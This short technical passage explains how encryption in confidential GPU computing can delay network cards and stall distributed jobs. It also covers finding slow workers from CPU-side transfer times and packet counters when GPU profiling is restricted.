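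Encryption can delay a network card in new ways, such as through a late key change, a replay window that is too small or a slow key lookup. When a GPU's traffic is routed through the CPU for encryption, the operator's hypervisor can pause the thread that encrypts it, and every other GPU then has to wait.

Confidential mode makes slow workers harder to find. Lin and colleagues identified them from the start and end times of each worker's operations, but NVIDIA disables detailed GPU profiling and restricts GPU timers in confidential mode, because precise timings could leak protected data. Asad and Grunseid therefore recommend measuring from the CPU side. For a network card, that means comparing its transfer times and packet counters with those of the other cards in its ring. If the card stays slow, its server can be taken out of the job.
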